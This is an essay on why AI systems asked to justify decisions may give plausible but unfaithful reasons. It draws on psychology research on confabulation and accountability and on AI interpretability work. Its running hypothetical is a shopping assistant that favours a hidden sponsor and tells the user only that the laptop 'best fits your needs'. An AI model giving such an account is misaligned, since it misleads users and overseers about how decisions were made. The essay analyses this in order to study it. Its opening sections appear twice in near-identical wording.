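# Why AI systems asked to justify their decisions may invent reasons

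## What it means for an AI's stated reason to be false

A person who gets a recommendation, a score or a refusal from an AI system can often ask why, and a language model (the kind of text-producing program behind today's chatbots) will reply in fluent prose. This reply is called a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it gave an answer or took an action. Self-explanations are easy to get and to read, and they may be the only reasons available to someone with no technical training. But a system may learn to give reasons that satisfy the person asking, whether or not those reasons had anything to do with the decision.

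Suppose a student asks an AI shopping assistant for a light laptop with a long battery life for under $900. It recommends one, and when she asks why, it answers, "it best fits your needs". Before the conversation, the shop had given the assistant instructions that she cannot see. They include a line naming the laptop's maker as a sponsor whose products the assistant should favour. Two laptops met her requirements about equally well, and without that line the assistant would have recommended the other one.

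Everything the answer says about the laptop could be true. It is light, the battery lasts, the price is under $900, and an independent reviewer might well rank it first. But the student asked what led to the choice, and the answer leaves out the factor that tipped it. She couldn't discover this by checking the weight, battery and price, because the falsehood is about how the assistant chose.

### Good reasons and actual reasons

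Philosophers have long distinguished good reasons for an action from the reasons people act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry separates normative reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which are the ones the agent acts on. In one of its examples, a government taxes sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity is a good reason for the tax. But if the government introduces it partly because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, reducing obesity is not, or not solely, the reason it acted.

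The laptop case is similar, except that a motivating reason requires an agent that takes something to count in favour of acting, and it is an open question whether a language model does this. The encyclopedia's third category, the explanatory reason, doesn't depend on the answer. An explanatory reason explains an action without necessarily justifying it or having motivated anyone, and the sponsorship line is at least an explanatory reason.

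Writing on AI makes a corresponding distinction between explanation and justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. The student received a justification worded as an explanation. Many early expert systems, programs that worked from hand-written rules, produced explanations by putting those rules into words. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, this proved inadequate, so developers began to supply arguments for the particular decision instead, and researchers argued that this made people more willing to adopt the systems. The review also warns that justification can turn into persuasion.

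Which cause counts as the answer depends on the alternative the asker has in mind. People who ask "why this?" generally mean "why this rather than that?", even when they don't mention the "that". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* treats this as one of the most important findings that philosophy and psychology offer the field. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, the student's needs explain why the assistant did not recommend a $2,000 gaming machine, but not why it recommended this laptop over the other one that met those needs equally well.

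*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) proposes that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output, and one of the questions it lists is whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. One can answer that question with a counterfactual test, by deleting the sponsorship line, leaving everything else alone, and asking again. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, one would have to ask many times. Suppose the assistant recommends the sponsored laptop in 80 runs out of 100 with the line and in 30 out of 100 without it. Then at most about 30 of those 80 recommendations would have happened anyway, and the line accounts for the other 50 or more. A careful tester would also delete an irrelevant line as a control, since small changes of wording can shift a model's answer for no reason that a person would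 recognise. The student, as a user of the assistant, cannot run these tests.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines two terms that most of the later discussion relies on. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful explanation of the laptop recommendation would name the factors that produced it. "It best fits your needs" is a highly plausible answer to the student's question, but an unfaithful one.

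They complained that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and they thought the confusion was dangerous. They described a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, presumably worse than one that nobody believes.

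A useful explanation isn't necessarily a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" its answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. So a finding that explanations help users decide doesn't show that the explanations are true.

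Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies and so leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". The shopping assistant's defenders could therefore argue that its answer names a real factor, since the student's needs did narrow a large catalogue to two machines, and omits another, as every explanation must. I would not dismiss that argument, but it is weaker than it seems.

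## What it means for an AI's stated reason to be false

A person who gets a recommendation, a score or a refusal from an AI system can often ask why, and a language model (the kind of text-producing program behind today's chatbots) will reply in fluent prose. This reply is a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it gave an answer or took an action. Self-explanations are easy to produce and to read, and they may be the only reasons available to someone with no technical training. But a system may learn to give reasons that satisfy the person asking, whether or not those reasons had anything to do with the decision.

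Suppose a student asks a shopping assistant for a light laptop with a long battery life for under $900. It recommends one, and when she asks why, it answers, "It best fits your needs." Before the conversation, the shop had given the assistant instructions she cannot see, including one to favour products from the laptop's maker, a sponsor. Another laptop met her requirements about equally well, and without that instruction the assistant would have recommended it instead.

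Everything the answer says about the laptop may be true. It is light, the battery lasts, the price is under $900, and an independent reviewer might well put it first. But the student asked what led to the choice, and the answer leaves out the factor that tipped it. Checking the weight, battery and price would not reveal the problem, because the answer is false about how the assistant chose.

### Good reasons and actual reasons

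Philosophers have long distinguished between a good reason for an action and the reason someone actually acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry calls the first a normative reason, which favours an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, and the second a motivating reason, in light of which the agent acts. In one of its examples, a government taxes sugary drinks, and reducing child obesity is a good reason to do so. But if the government introduces the tax partly because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, reducing obesity is not, or not solely, the reason for which it acted.

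The laptop case has the same structure, but it is an open question whether a language model has motivating reasons, since these require an agent that takes something to count in favour of acting. The sponsorship line is at least an explanatory reason, the encyclopedia's third category, which explains an action without necessarily justifying it or having motivated anyone.

Writing on AI makes a corresponding distinction between explanation and justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision came about. The student got a justification worded as an explanation. Many early expert systems, programs that worked from hand-written rules, explained themselves by putting those rules into words. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, this proved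 inadequate, and developers began to supply arguments for the particular decision instead. Researchers argued that people adopted the systems more readily as a result, but the review warns that justification can turn into persuasion.

Which cause counts as the answer depends on the alternative the asker has in mind. People who ask "why this?" generally mean "why this rather than that?", even if they don't say the "that". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* treats this as one of the most important findings from philosophy and psychology for the field. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the alternative was leaving it closed. It is useless when the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, the student's needs explain why the assistant did not recommend a $2,000 gaming machine,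 but not why it recommended this laptop over the other one that met them equally well.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) proposes that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output, and one of the questions it lists is whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. A counterfactual test of the assistant's stated reason would delete the sponsorship line, leave everything else unchanged, and repeat the question many times, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Suppose the assistant recommends the sponsored laptop in 80 runs out of 100 with the line and in 30 out of 100 without it. Then at most about 30 of those 80 recommendations would have happened anyway, and the line accounts for the other 50 or more. A careful tester would also delete an irrelevant line as a control, since small changes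 of wording can shift a model's answer for no reason that a person would recognise. The student cannot run these tests because she has no way to delete lines from the assistant's instructions.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, a distinction that later work on self-explanations relies on. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In the laptop example, a faithful explanation would name the factors that produced the recommendation. "It best fits your needs" is highly plausible but unfaithful as an answer to the student's question.

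"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and that this is dangerous. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge will act on it.

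Evidence that explanations help users decide doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" its answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system, because they would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and so trust the answers that were right. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

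Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it always loses something, and Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". The shopping assistant's answer is partly faithful, because the student's needs really did cut a large catalogue down to two machines. It still fails on the point she asked about, because it omits the factor that decided between those two. That factor is also the one most likely to change how far she trusts the advice.

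### Four ways to say something false

Several words could describe what the assistant did, and they imply different accusations. Most of them differ in whether the speaker has access to the real cause of the decision and whether the speaker represents the statement as false, meaning that it holds the information that the statement is false in some form that could affect its output.

A false reason is a lie only if the answer to the second question is yes. A shop clerk who knows he recommended a product for the commission, but talks about its battery life, is lying about his reasons even if what he says about the battery is correct. In confabulation, the answer to both questions is no. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes people who give ill-grounded explanations of their own choices because they have no access to the actual causes, and who sincerely believe those explanations.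 Psychologists have produced confabulation in experiments with ordinary shoppers' choices.

Rationalisation is building acceptable reasons for a decision already reached on other grounds. The word entered psychoanalysis in 1908 for cases in which the person does not recognise the real motive. People also rationalise knowingly, so the term means only that the decision came before the reasons, not that the person is unaware of the real motive. Factual hallucination is different because it is a model's confident false statement about the world, not about its own reasons. An assistant that overstates the laptop's battery life is hallucinating, whatever determined its choice.

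Bortolotti distinguishes these cases with a thought experiment. Three people each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, and each says it was the brightest. Sylvia chose it because she believed it was the brightest, so her explanation is accurate even though her belief is false. Roberto chose it because of its position, without knowing this, and confabulates. Swati also chose by position, but she hears the question as a request for a justification and gives a generally sensible reason for choosing stockings. An assistant would be like Sylvia if it picked a laptop because of a battery figure it had hallucinated, and then cited that figure. Its answer would be faithful but wrong about the laptop, the reverse of the sponsored recommendation.

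The sponsorship line is in the text that the sponsored assistant is processing, so the model could quote it. But the model may have no way to tell whether the line changed its choice, just as a clerk may know that he earns a commission and honestly not know whether it swayed him.

A false stated reason might be called "confabulation", but the definition of that word is disputed even for people. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* discusses the standard account, on which confabulation is false memory, and a rival on which the key feature is that the claim is ill-grounded, so that someone could confabulate and happen to be right. Both accounts were developed for human beings, who remember and believe things. The clause "without intending to deceive" is informative about a person, who could have intended to deceive. Applied to a model, it may be trivially true, or it may assume an innocence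 that nobody has established. Some writers also use "confabulation" in place of "hallucination" for every false output, which obscures the difference between a wrong battery figure and a wrong account of a choice. For a model, the word is most defensible in a narrow sense, as a false account of the model's own reasons where there is no evidence that the model represents the account as false.

### Where a model's reasons come from

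A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and repeats. The model first learned these probabilities by predicting the next token across an enormous body of human writing. That writing is full of people giving reasons for what they bought, so "it best fits your needs" is a likely continuation of "why this laptop?" however the model picked the laptop. The same procedure produces both the recommendation and the reason. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Plausible to Actionable*, saying that models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. That may be too strong, since models are designed so that the computation for later tokens can use intermediate results from earlier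 ones. How much those results influence the stated reason remains an empirical question.

A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats it as one form of explanation, alongside highlighted input and free-text rationales. Developers first prompted models to write these steps because they often improved the answers, and now train many models to write them at length. Some products show users the whole chain, some show a summary, and some show nothing. A chain that nobody outside the company reads is working material, but it becomes a stated reason once the product shows it to a user as the grounds for its answer.

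The order of writing matters because each token becomes input for the next. If the assistant names the laptop and then gives its reasons, the reasons cannot have caused the choice. If it writes a comparison first and names the laptop last, the comparison could have influenced the choice, but the sponsorship line may already have determined the choice and slanted the comparison towards the sponsored machine. Older systems could separate the choice from the explanation completely. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes a design in which one model chose the moves in a game and a second, trained on explanations from human players, supplied the commentary. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking a model for an explanation can also change the decision itself, so the assistant might have recommended a different laptop if it had not been asked for reasons.

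Prediction of human text does not by itself make a helpful assistant, so developers add preference training. The model produces two responses to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. From many such pairs the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response *x* a score *r(x)*. In the usual set-up the scores have to fit the raters' choices through the formula

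P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points about 88%. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its responses earn higher scores on average, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. They include the penalty because the reward model only approximates the raters, and an assistant pushed far enough toward high scores will produce text that scores well but isn't good. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the pairs.

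The formula does not refer to causes. A rater sees a request and two responses, and the score reflects which response the rater preferred. For arithmetic or computer code, developers can also use a program to check the result, but they have no such check for answers to "why did you choose it?"

### The concern as five claims

Put together, these pieces make an argument that one can take apart and test.

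1. People and institutions demand reasons. Users ask, and so do some regulators: *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) names Berlin's data protection authority as the first to require a justification for decisions that involve automatic data processing.
2. The system has limited access to its real reasons, so that even a model with every incentive to be accurate might give the wrong ones.
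3. Whoever judges the explanation cannot check it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility.
4. Training rewards what the judge likes.
5. The resulting reasons persuade readers. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

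The fourth claim is older than today's chatbots. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warned that tuning explanations to satisfy subjective demands might, deliberately or not, produce "misleading but plausible explanations", and compared this to admissions decisions that cite "leadership" or "originality" and often disguise racial or gender discrimination. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, argued that human evaluation can cause this problem. People trust explanations that match what they already expect, so past a certain point the evaluation rewards explanations that agree with a mistaken user over explanations that describe the model accurately. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, writes about models that explain human decisions, not their own, but its list of weaker systems that could pass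 for real explainers includes a relevant example, a "judge-optimized rationale generator" selected because its reasons sound right.

Some of the five claims matter more than others. Even if the second were false, the problem would remain, since a model with perfect access to its reasons could still learn to give more agreeable ones, though that would be closer to lying than to confabulation. The third matters more. If whoever grades the shopping assistant can run the counterfactual test, a false reason lowers its score, and the training that favoured the reassuring answer now discourages it. The fourth does harm only when the reasons raters like differ from the true ones. If raters preferred an assistant that mentions its sponsor, they would train it to do so.

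## How people invent reasons, and what being held to account changes

People often do not know what caused their own choices, and they think differently when they expect to have to justify a choice. Psychologists have studied both phenomena for about fifty years. In the most useful experiments, researchers control the real cause of a choice so they can compare it with the reason the person gives.

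### The right-hand stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment presented to passers-by in a shop as a consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked 52 people which pair was the best quality, and then asked why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers found this effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people with the smell of the garments.

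Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices using general theories about why people choose things. Quality is a plausible cause of preferring one pair of stockings and position isn't, so people cite quality. On this account, a stated reason can still be correct, because the real cause is often obvious, but the speaker infers it much as a stranger would.

Their best evidence for the comparison with a stranger comes from a different experiment. In it, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passage then guessed what effect it would have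 had, and their guesses were extremely close to what the readers had reported. Reading the passage gave students no visible advantage in judging its effect.

Another of their experiments resembles the counterfactual test of the shopping assistant. Eighty-one students memorised word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt a particular answer later. "Ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make students say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

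When the researchers asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students the cue had influenced by subtracting the number who gave the answer without a cue from the number of cued students who gave it. They then divided the number of students who claimed an influence by that estimate, and the results ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported an influence that was really there, and for others, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the cue had probably influenced. A test of AI explanations that counts only the acknowledgement rate, the share of explanations that mention a given factor, could go wrong in the same two directions.

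These experiments can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own predictions about which factors would matter turned out no better than the participants' reports. But in one experiment, most of the participants who watched a badly focused film correctly said that the focus hadn't affected their ratings of it.

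*Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, a 1981 critique, argued that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively. It also argued that their data did not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues that lead participants towards the answers they think the researcher wants. This could apply to the stockings experiment, because an interviewer who asks which pair is the best quality has already suggested that a sensible reason would be about quality.

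Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, objected more specifically that researchers in many studies of unconscious influence ask people about the wrong thing. Shoppers may inspect the stockings from left to right, keep the best pair so far in mind, and switch whenever the next one seems no worse. If the pairs are identical, they will end up choosing the rightmost one. A shopper who chose this way did compare the pairs on quality, as she says, and position mattered only because it set the order of the comparisons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which a person may be able to observe, with the causes of that process.

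This supports introspection more than it supports the stated reason. The shopper may know that she compared the pairs. But the pairs were identical, so she is still wrong to give better quality as the reason she chose this one over the others. If it had hung on the left, she would probably have chosen a different pair.

Newell and Shanks didn't persuade everyone in their own field either. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that weak measures of awareness limit the evidence, but thought the critique understated how much evidence there was. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, accepted the case against an intelligent unconscious that makes people's decisions for them, but worried that unwary readers would conclude that unconscious influences don't exist at all. Wilson himself had conceded by 2002 that the 1977 claims went too far. The more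 modest claim that people sometimes give false reasons in good faith survives these objections.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stocking study also can't show that any particular person was mistaken about their reason, because some people who chose the right-most pair would have chosen it wherever it hung. To show that an individual's reason is false, an experimenter has to know what that individual was responding to.

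Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues could know this because surgeons had cut their patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres, to control severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people only the left one can speak, so the experimenters could show a picture to the half of the brain that couldn't talk about it. In the best-known trial, from the 1970s, a patient called P.S. saw a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then had to choose matching pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right hemisphere controls. The shovel went with the snow, but when Gazzaniga asked him about his choices, P.S. answered without hesitation that the chicken went with the claw, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

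His speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow. It produced a reason that fitted everything in view, when it could have said "I don't know". Gazzaniga called the process behind such answers "the interpreter" and believed that it operates in everyone, which is a large generalization from a few patients with long histories of epilepsy. Still, the trial shows that a fluent reason can come from a part of a system that had no access to the cause. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a game-playing system with the same structure, in which one model chooses the moves and another supplies the commentary.

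In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to get a comparable result from 120 ordinary people. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The participant pointed to one, and the experimenter slid it across the table so the participant could pick it up and explain the choice. For three of the 15 pairs each participant saw, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the face the participant had not chosen.

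Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. Counting every sign of detection, including what people said in interviews afterwards, raised the figure to no more than 26%. People detected somewhat more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

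Some people gave reasons that could not have applied to their original choice, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original, such as a smile when the photograph they now held showed a solemn face, so traces of the real choice sometimes survived. Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a switch. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices the person had never made.

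Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. The effect also occurs with taste and smell. When Hall and his colleagues (2010) secretly switched the contents of sample containers, people detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) offered the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which had been widely cited but almost never followed up.

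These results don't show that people invent all their reasons. Someone handed a photograph they didn't choose may simply describe what is attractive about it, and most choices in life don't involve sleight of hand. Johansson and colleagues suggest that confabulation may be the norm, but only as a radical reading of their results. Still, the raters' scores for confidence and detail did not separate the true reasons from the false ones, and Jacovi and Goldberg would expect the same of people reading a model's explanations.

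### Answering to an audience

In most of these experiments, people had little to gain from one answer over another. Nisbett and Wilson designed theirs that way so that pride wouldn't influence the answers. Outside the laboratory, people who ask for reasons usually also approve or disapprove of what they hear, and anticipating this can affect a decision before anyone has explained it.

Even a private request for reasons can change what people choose. Wilson and colleagues asked some students to write down why they liked or disliked several posters before choosing one to take home. Weeks later, those students were less satisfied with their posters than students who had chosen without giving reasons. The researchers suspected that people shift towards whatever preference is easiest to put into words.

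Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify one's views or choices to someone else. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested its effects on 325 people, who gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants expected total anonymity, while others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a stranger who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the other half stated a position first.

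The researchers scored the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. A person who sees only one side of an issue gets a 1, and the score rises as people recognise several considerations and work out how they relate. These were the averages:

| Audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
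| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants' thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and expected an audience whose views they did not know. They could not guess what the listener wanted to hear, so they seem to have prepared for objections from several directions. Once they had taken a position, expecting an audience led them to write simpler thoughts that mostly supported what they had already said. Taking a position did not cause this by itself, because people who expected no audience wrote about equally complex thoughts whether they wrote them before or after taking one.

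Participants who knew the listener's politics shifted their answers towards the listener's views. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal, people with no audience averaged 4.8, those expecting a liberal listener 5.5, and those expecting a conservative 4.4. The shift was significant only among people who had written down their thoughts first, and much of it disappeared when the researchers took those thoughts into account. So participants had partly persuaded themselves, as well as telling the listener what they thought the listener wanted to hear.

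The effects are modest for a seven-point scale, and the sample leaned liberal. But other experiments pointed the same way, and Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed them in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, which is still the standard reference. They concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under particular conditions. People must learn that they will have to answer for a judgement before they form it, and they must not know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, is reasonably well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people reached the judgement than in its outcome. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement at all.

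According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability reduces errors that come from inattention but not errors that come from ignorance, since someone who has never learned a rule of probability can't apply it by trying harder. Accountability makes bias worse when the biased option is also the easiest one to defend. In a 1989 study of shopping decisions, Itamar Simonson found that people who expected to justify their choice were more likely to pick a product in the middle of the range, apparently because a compromise is easy to explain.

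*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. In a review of management research, Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

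Lerner and Tetlock's preference for judging process over outcome has needed the most revision. In laboratory studies, people who answer for results tend to become defensive, while people who answer for their method weigh the evidence more evenly. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen suggest that this advantage may exist only in tasks where people have to weigh and combine all the information. But *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) reports that in a ten-month forecasting tournament, forecasters who answered for their accuracy beat those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The forecasters judged on reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others, and combining the two kinds of accountability produced some of both benefits.

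Events eventually show whether a forecast was right. But someone judging the forecaster's method has only the forecaster's account of it, and people can learn to write a good account. Events usually don't show whether the reason someone gives for a past choice is the real one, so the person asking also has to rely on the account. The accountability studies mostly measured how carefully people thought and which positions they took. They rarely checked whether the reason someone gave was the one that had decided the matter.

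### Why invented reasons might be useful

People produce false reasons so readily that doing so is probably not just a malfunction. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, proposed that reasoning evolved for argument. On their account, people give reasons to persuade others, and examine other people's reasons to avoid being persuaded too easily. A person who looks only for points in favour of her own view is acting as an advocate, and her listeners supply the criticism.

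Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* with a version of the choice-blindness trick. Participants solved reasoning problems, wrote arguments for their answers, and then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong. This fits the theory but doesn't establish why reasoning evolved, and people might go easy on their own arguments for another reason, such as overconfidence. The theory also relies on listeners who can evaluate what they hear. Listeners can evaluate an argument about capital punishment, but not a claim like "I chose this one for its battery life", because the relevant evidence is inside the speaker.

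Robert Kurzban (2010), in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, compared the conscious, talking part of the mind to a government's press secretary, who presents decisions in a good light and often has no part in making them. Not knowing the embarrassing facts can help her, because she can then deny them sincerely. This would explain why people who confabulate sound so sure. It would also mean that an honest speaker can serve a dishonest purpose if something keeps her from knowing the facts. The comparison fits the stockings less well, because people's reputations rarely depend on why they chose a pair of stockings.

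Fiery Cushman defended invented reasons in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). Besides reasoning, people act on habit, instinct and social custom, which can carry useful information that nobody has put into words. After acting, a person may work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, adopt them, and use them in later reasoning. For example, a woman who always avoids a certain street out of habit might tell a friend that it is unsafe. She has made up the belief to fit the habit, but if the habit began after bad experiences that she has forgotten, the belief may be roughly true, and it will help when a visitor asks her for directions.

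The benefit depends on the action having had a sensible cause. The position of a pair of stockings is unrelated to their quality, so a shopper who concludes that the right-hand pair is better has learned something false. Likewise, the student has no good reason to infer from the assistant's recommendation that the sponsored laptop suits her better than its rival, because the recommendation resulted from a sponsorship deal.

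### From people to machines

People justify themselves largely because they want to think well of themselves and care about their standing with others who will remember what they said. In the 1989 experiment, participants who expected an audience reported more nervousness than those who didn't (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), as well as more embarrassment and discomfort. Nobody has shown that a language model has these motives or feelings, so they are a poor basis for predicting that a model will rationalise.

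Nisbett and Wilson's explanation can apply without those motives, though, because it requires only a speaker who knows what usually causes choices and has poor access to what caused a particular one. A language model has that general knowledge, and researchers have begun to test how much access it has to the causes of its own choices. Models also learn from text written by people with reputations to protect, so a model could reproduce their habits of self-justification without having a self-image to defend.

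Preference training can let an audience affect a model without embarrassing it. Raters reveal their tastes by comparing a great many responses, which makes them more like Tetlock's audience whose views are known than his audience whose views are unknown. The student's question to the shopping assistant is also unpromising by Lerner and Tetlock's standards, because she asks after the assistant has made its recommendation, has already told it what she cares about, and can't see how it chose.

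Models are much easier to study than people in one respect, because each run can start afresh. In the counterfactual test, a tester can therefore estimate how much the sponsorship line affected the shopping assistant's advice to one student. A psychologist can't send a shopper back to the same display with no memory of the first visit and the stockings in a different order. Nisbett and Wilson needed 52 people to detect the effect of position, and even then they couldn't say which of those people it had influenced.

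## What a language model can report about its own decisions

Researchers disagree about how much a language model can report about its own decisions. Some think it can't give any real account of them because of the way it produces text. Others have measured how informative its explanations are and found that they do contain some information about its decisions.

### Why an explanation need not draw on the decision

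When the student asks why the shopping assistant chose that laptop, the software gives the model the whole conversation again, including the shop's hidden instructions, her request, the recommendation and her new question. The model then continues this text token by token, which it can do without looking up how it chose the laptop.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model working through a problem to a person solving one on a whiteboard while their memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. They would leave themselves useful notes, but these wouldn't have to include every calculation and could be in a code that an onlooker would misread. If the onlooker asked why a certain word was there, the person could only read the board and work out a likely reason.

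A chain of thought does not necessarily explain a model's answer, even though the model writes it first and uses it to reach that answer. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. The program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42, and it needs the earlier numbers to calculate the later ones, but the list doesn't explain how it got 42. The program could also add ten to every number it wrote down and subtract ten whenever it read one back. The list would then mislead a human reader, but the program could still use it to calculate the next number.

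*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that when someone asks a model to explain an output, the explanation simply comes from another run of the model. A true explanation would have to refer to what produced the original output, such as the training data or the model's internal activity, and it can't reflect that information if the model has no access to it while writing. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the explanation still isn't based on what produced the answer. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are about, and thinks that even "rationalisation" implies too much introspection.

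Sarkar illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that the case could be found in legal databases. Sarkar proposes that chatbots answer a request for an explanation with a disclaimer, followed by arguments for and against the output for the user to weigh.

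The argument depends on a condition that current models only partly meet. Levy and colleagues point out that a model rebuilds the same internal states from the text at every step. (In practice, the software stores most of them to save time.) So while the assistant writes its explanation, the intermediate results that led to the recommendation are present again, and later tokens can draw on them.

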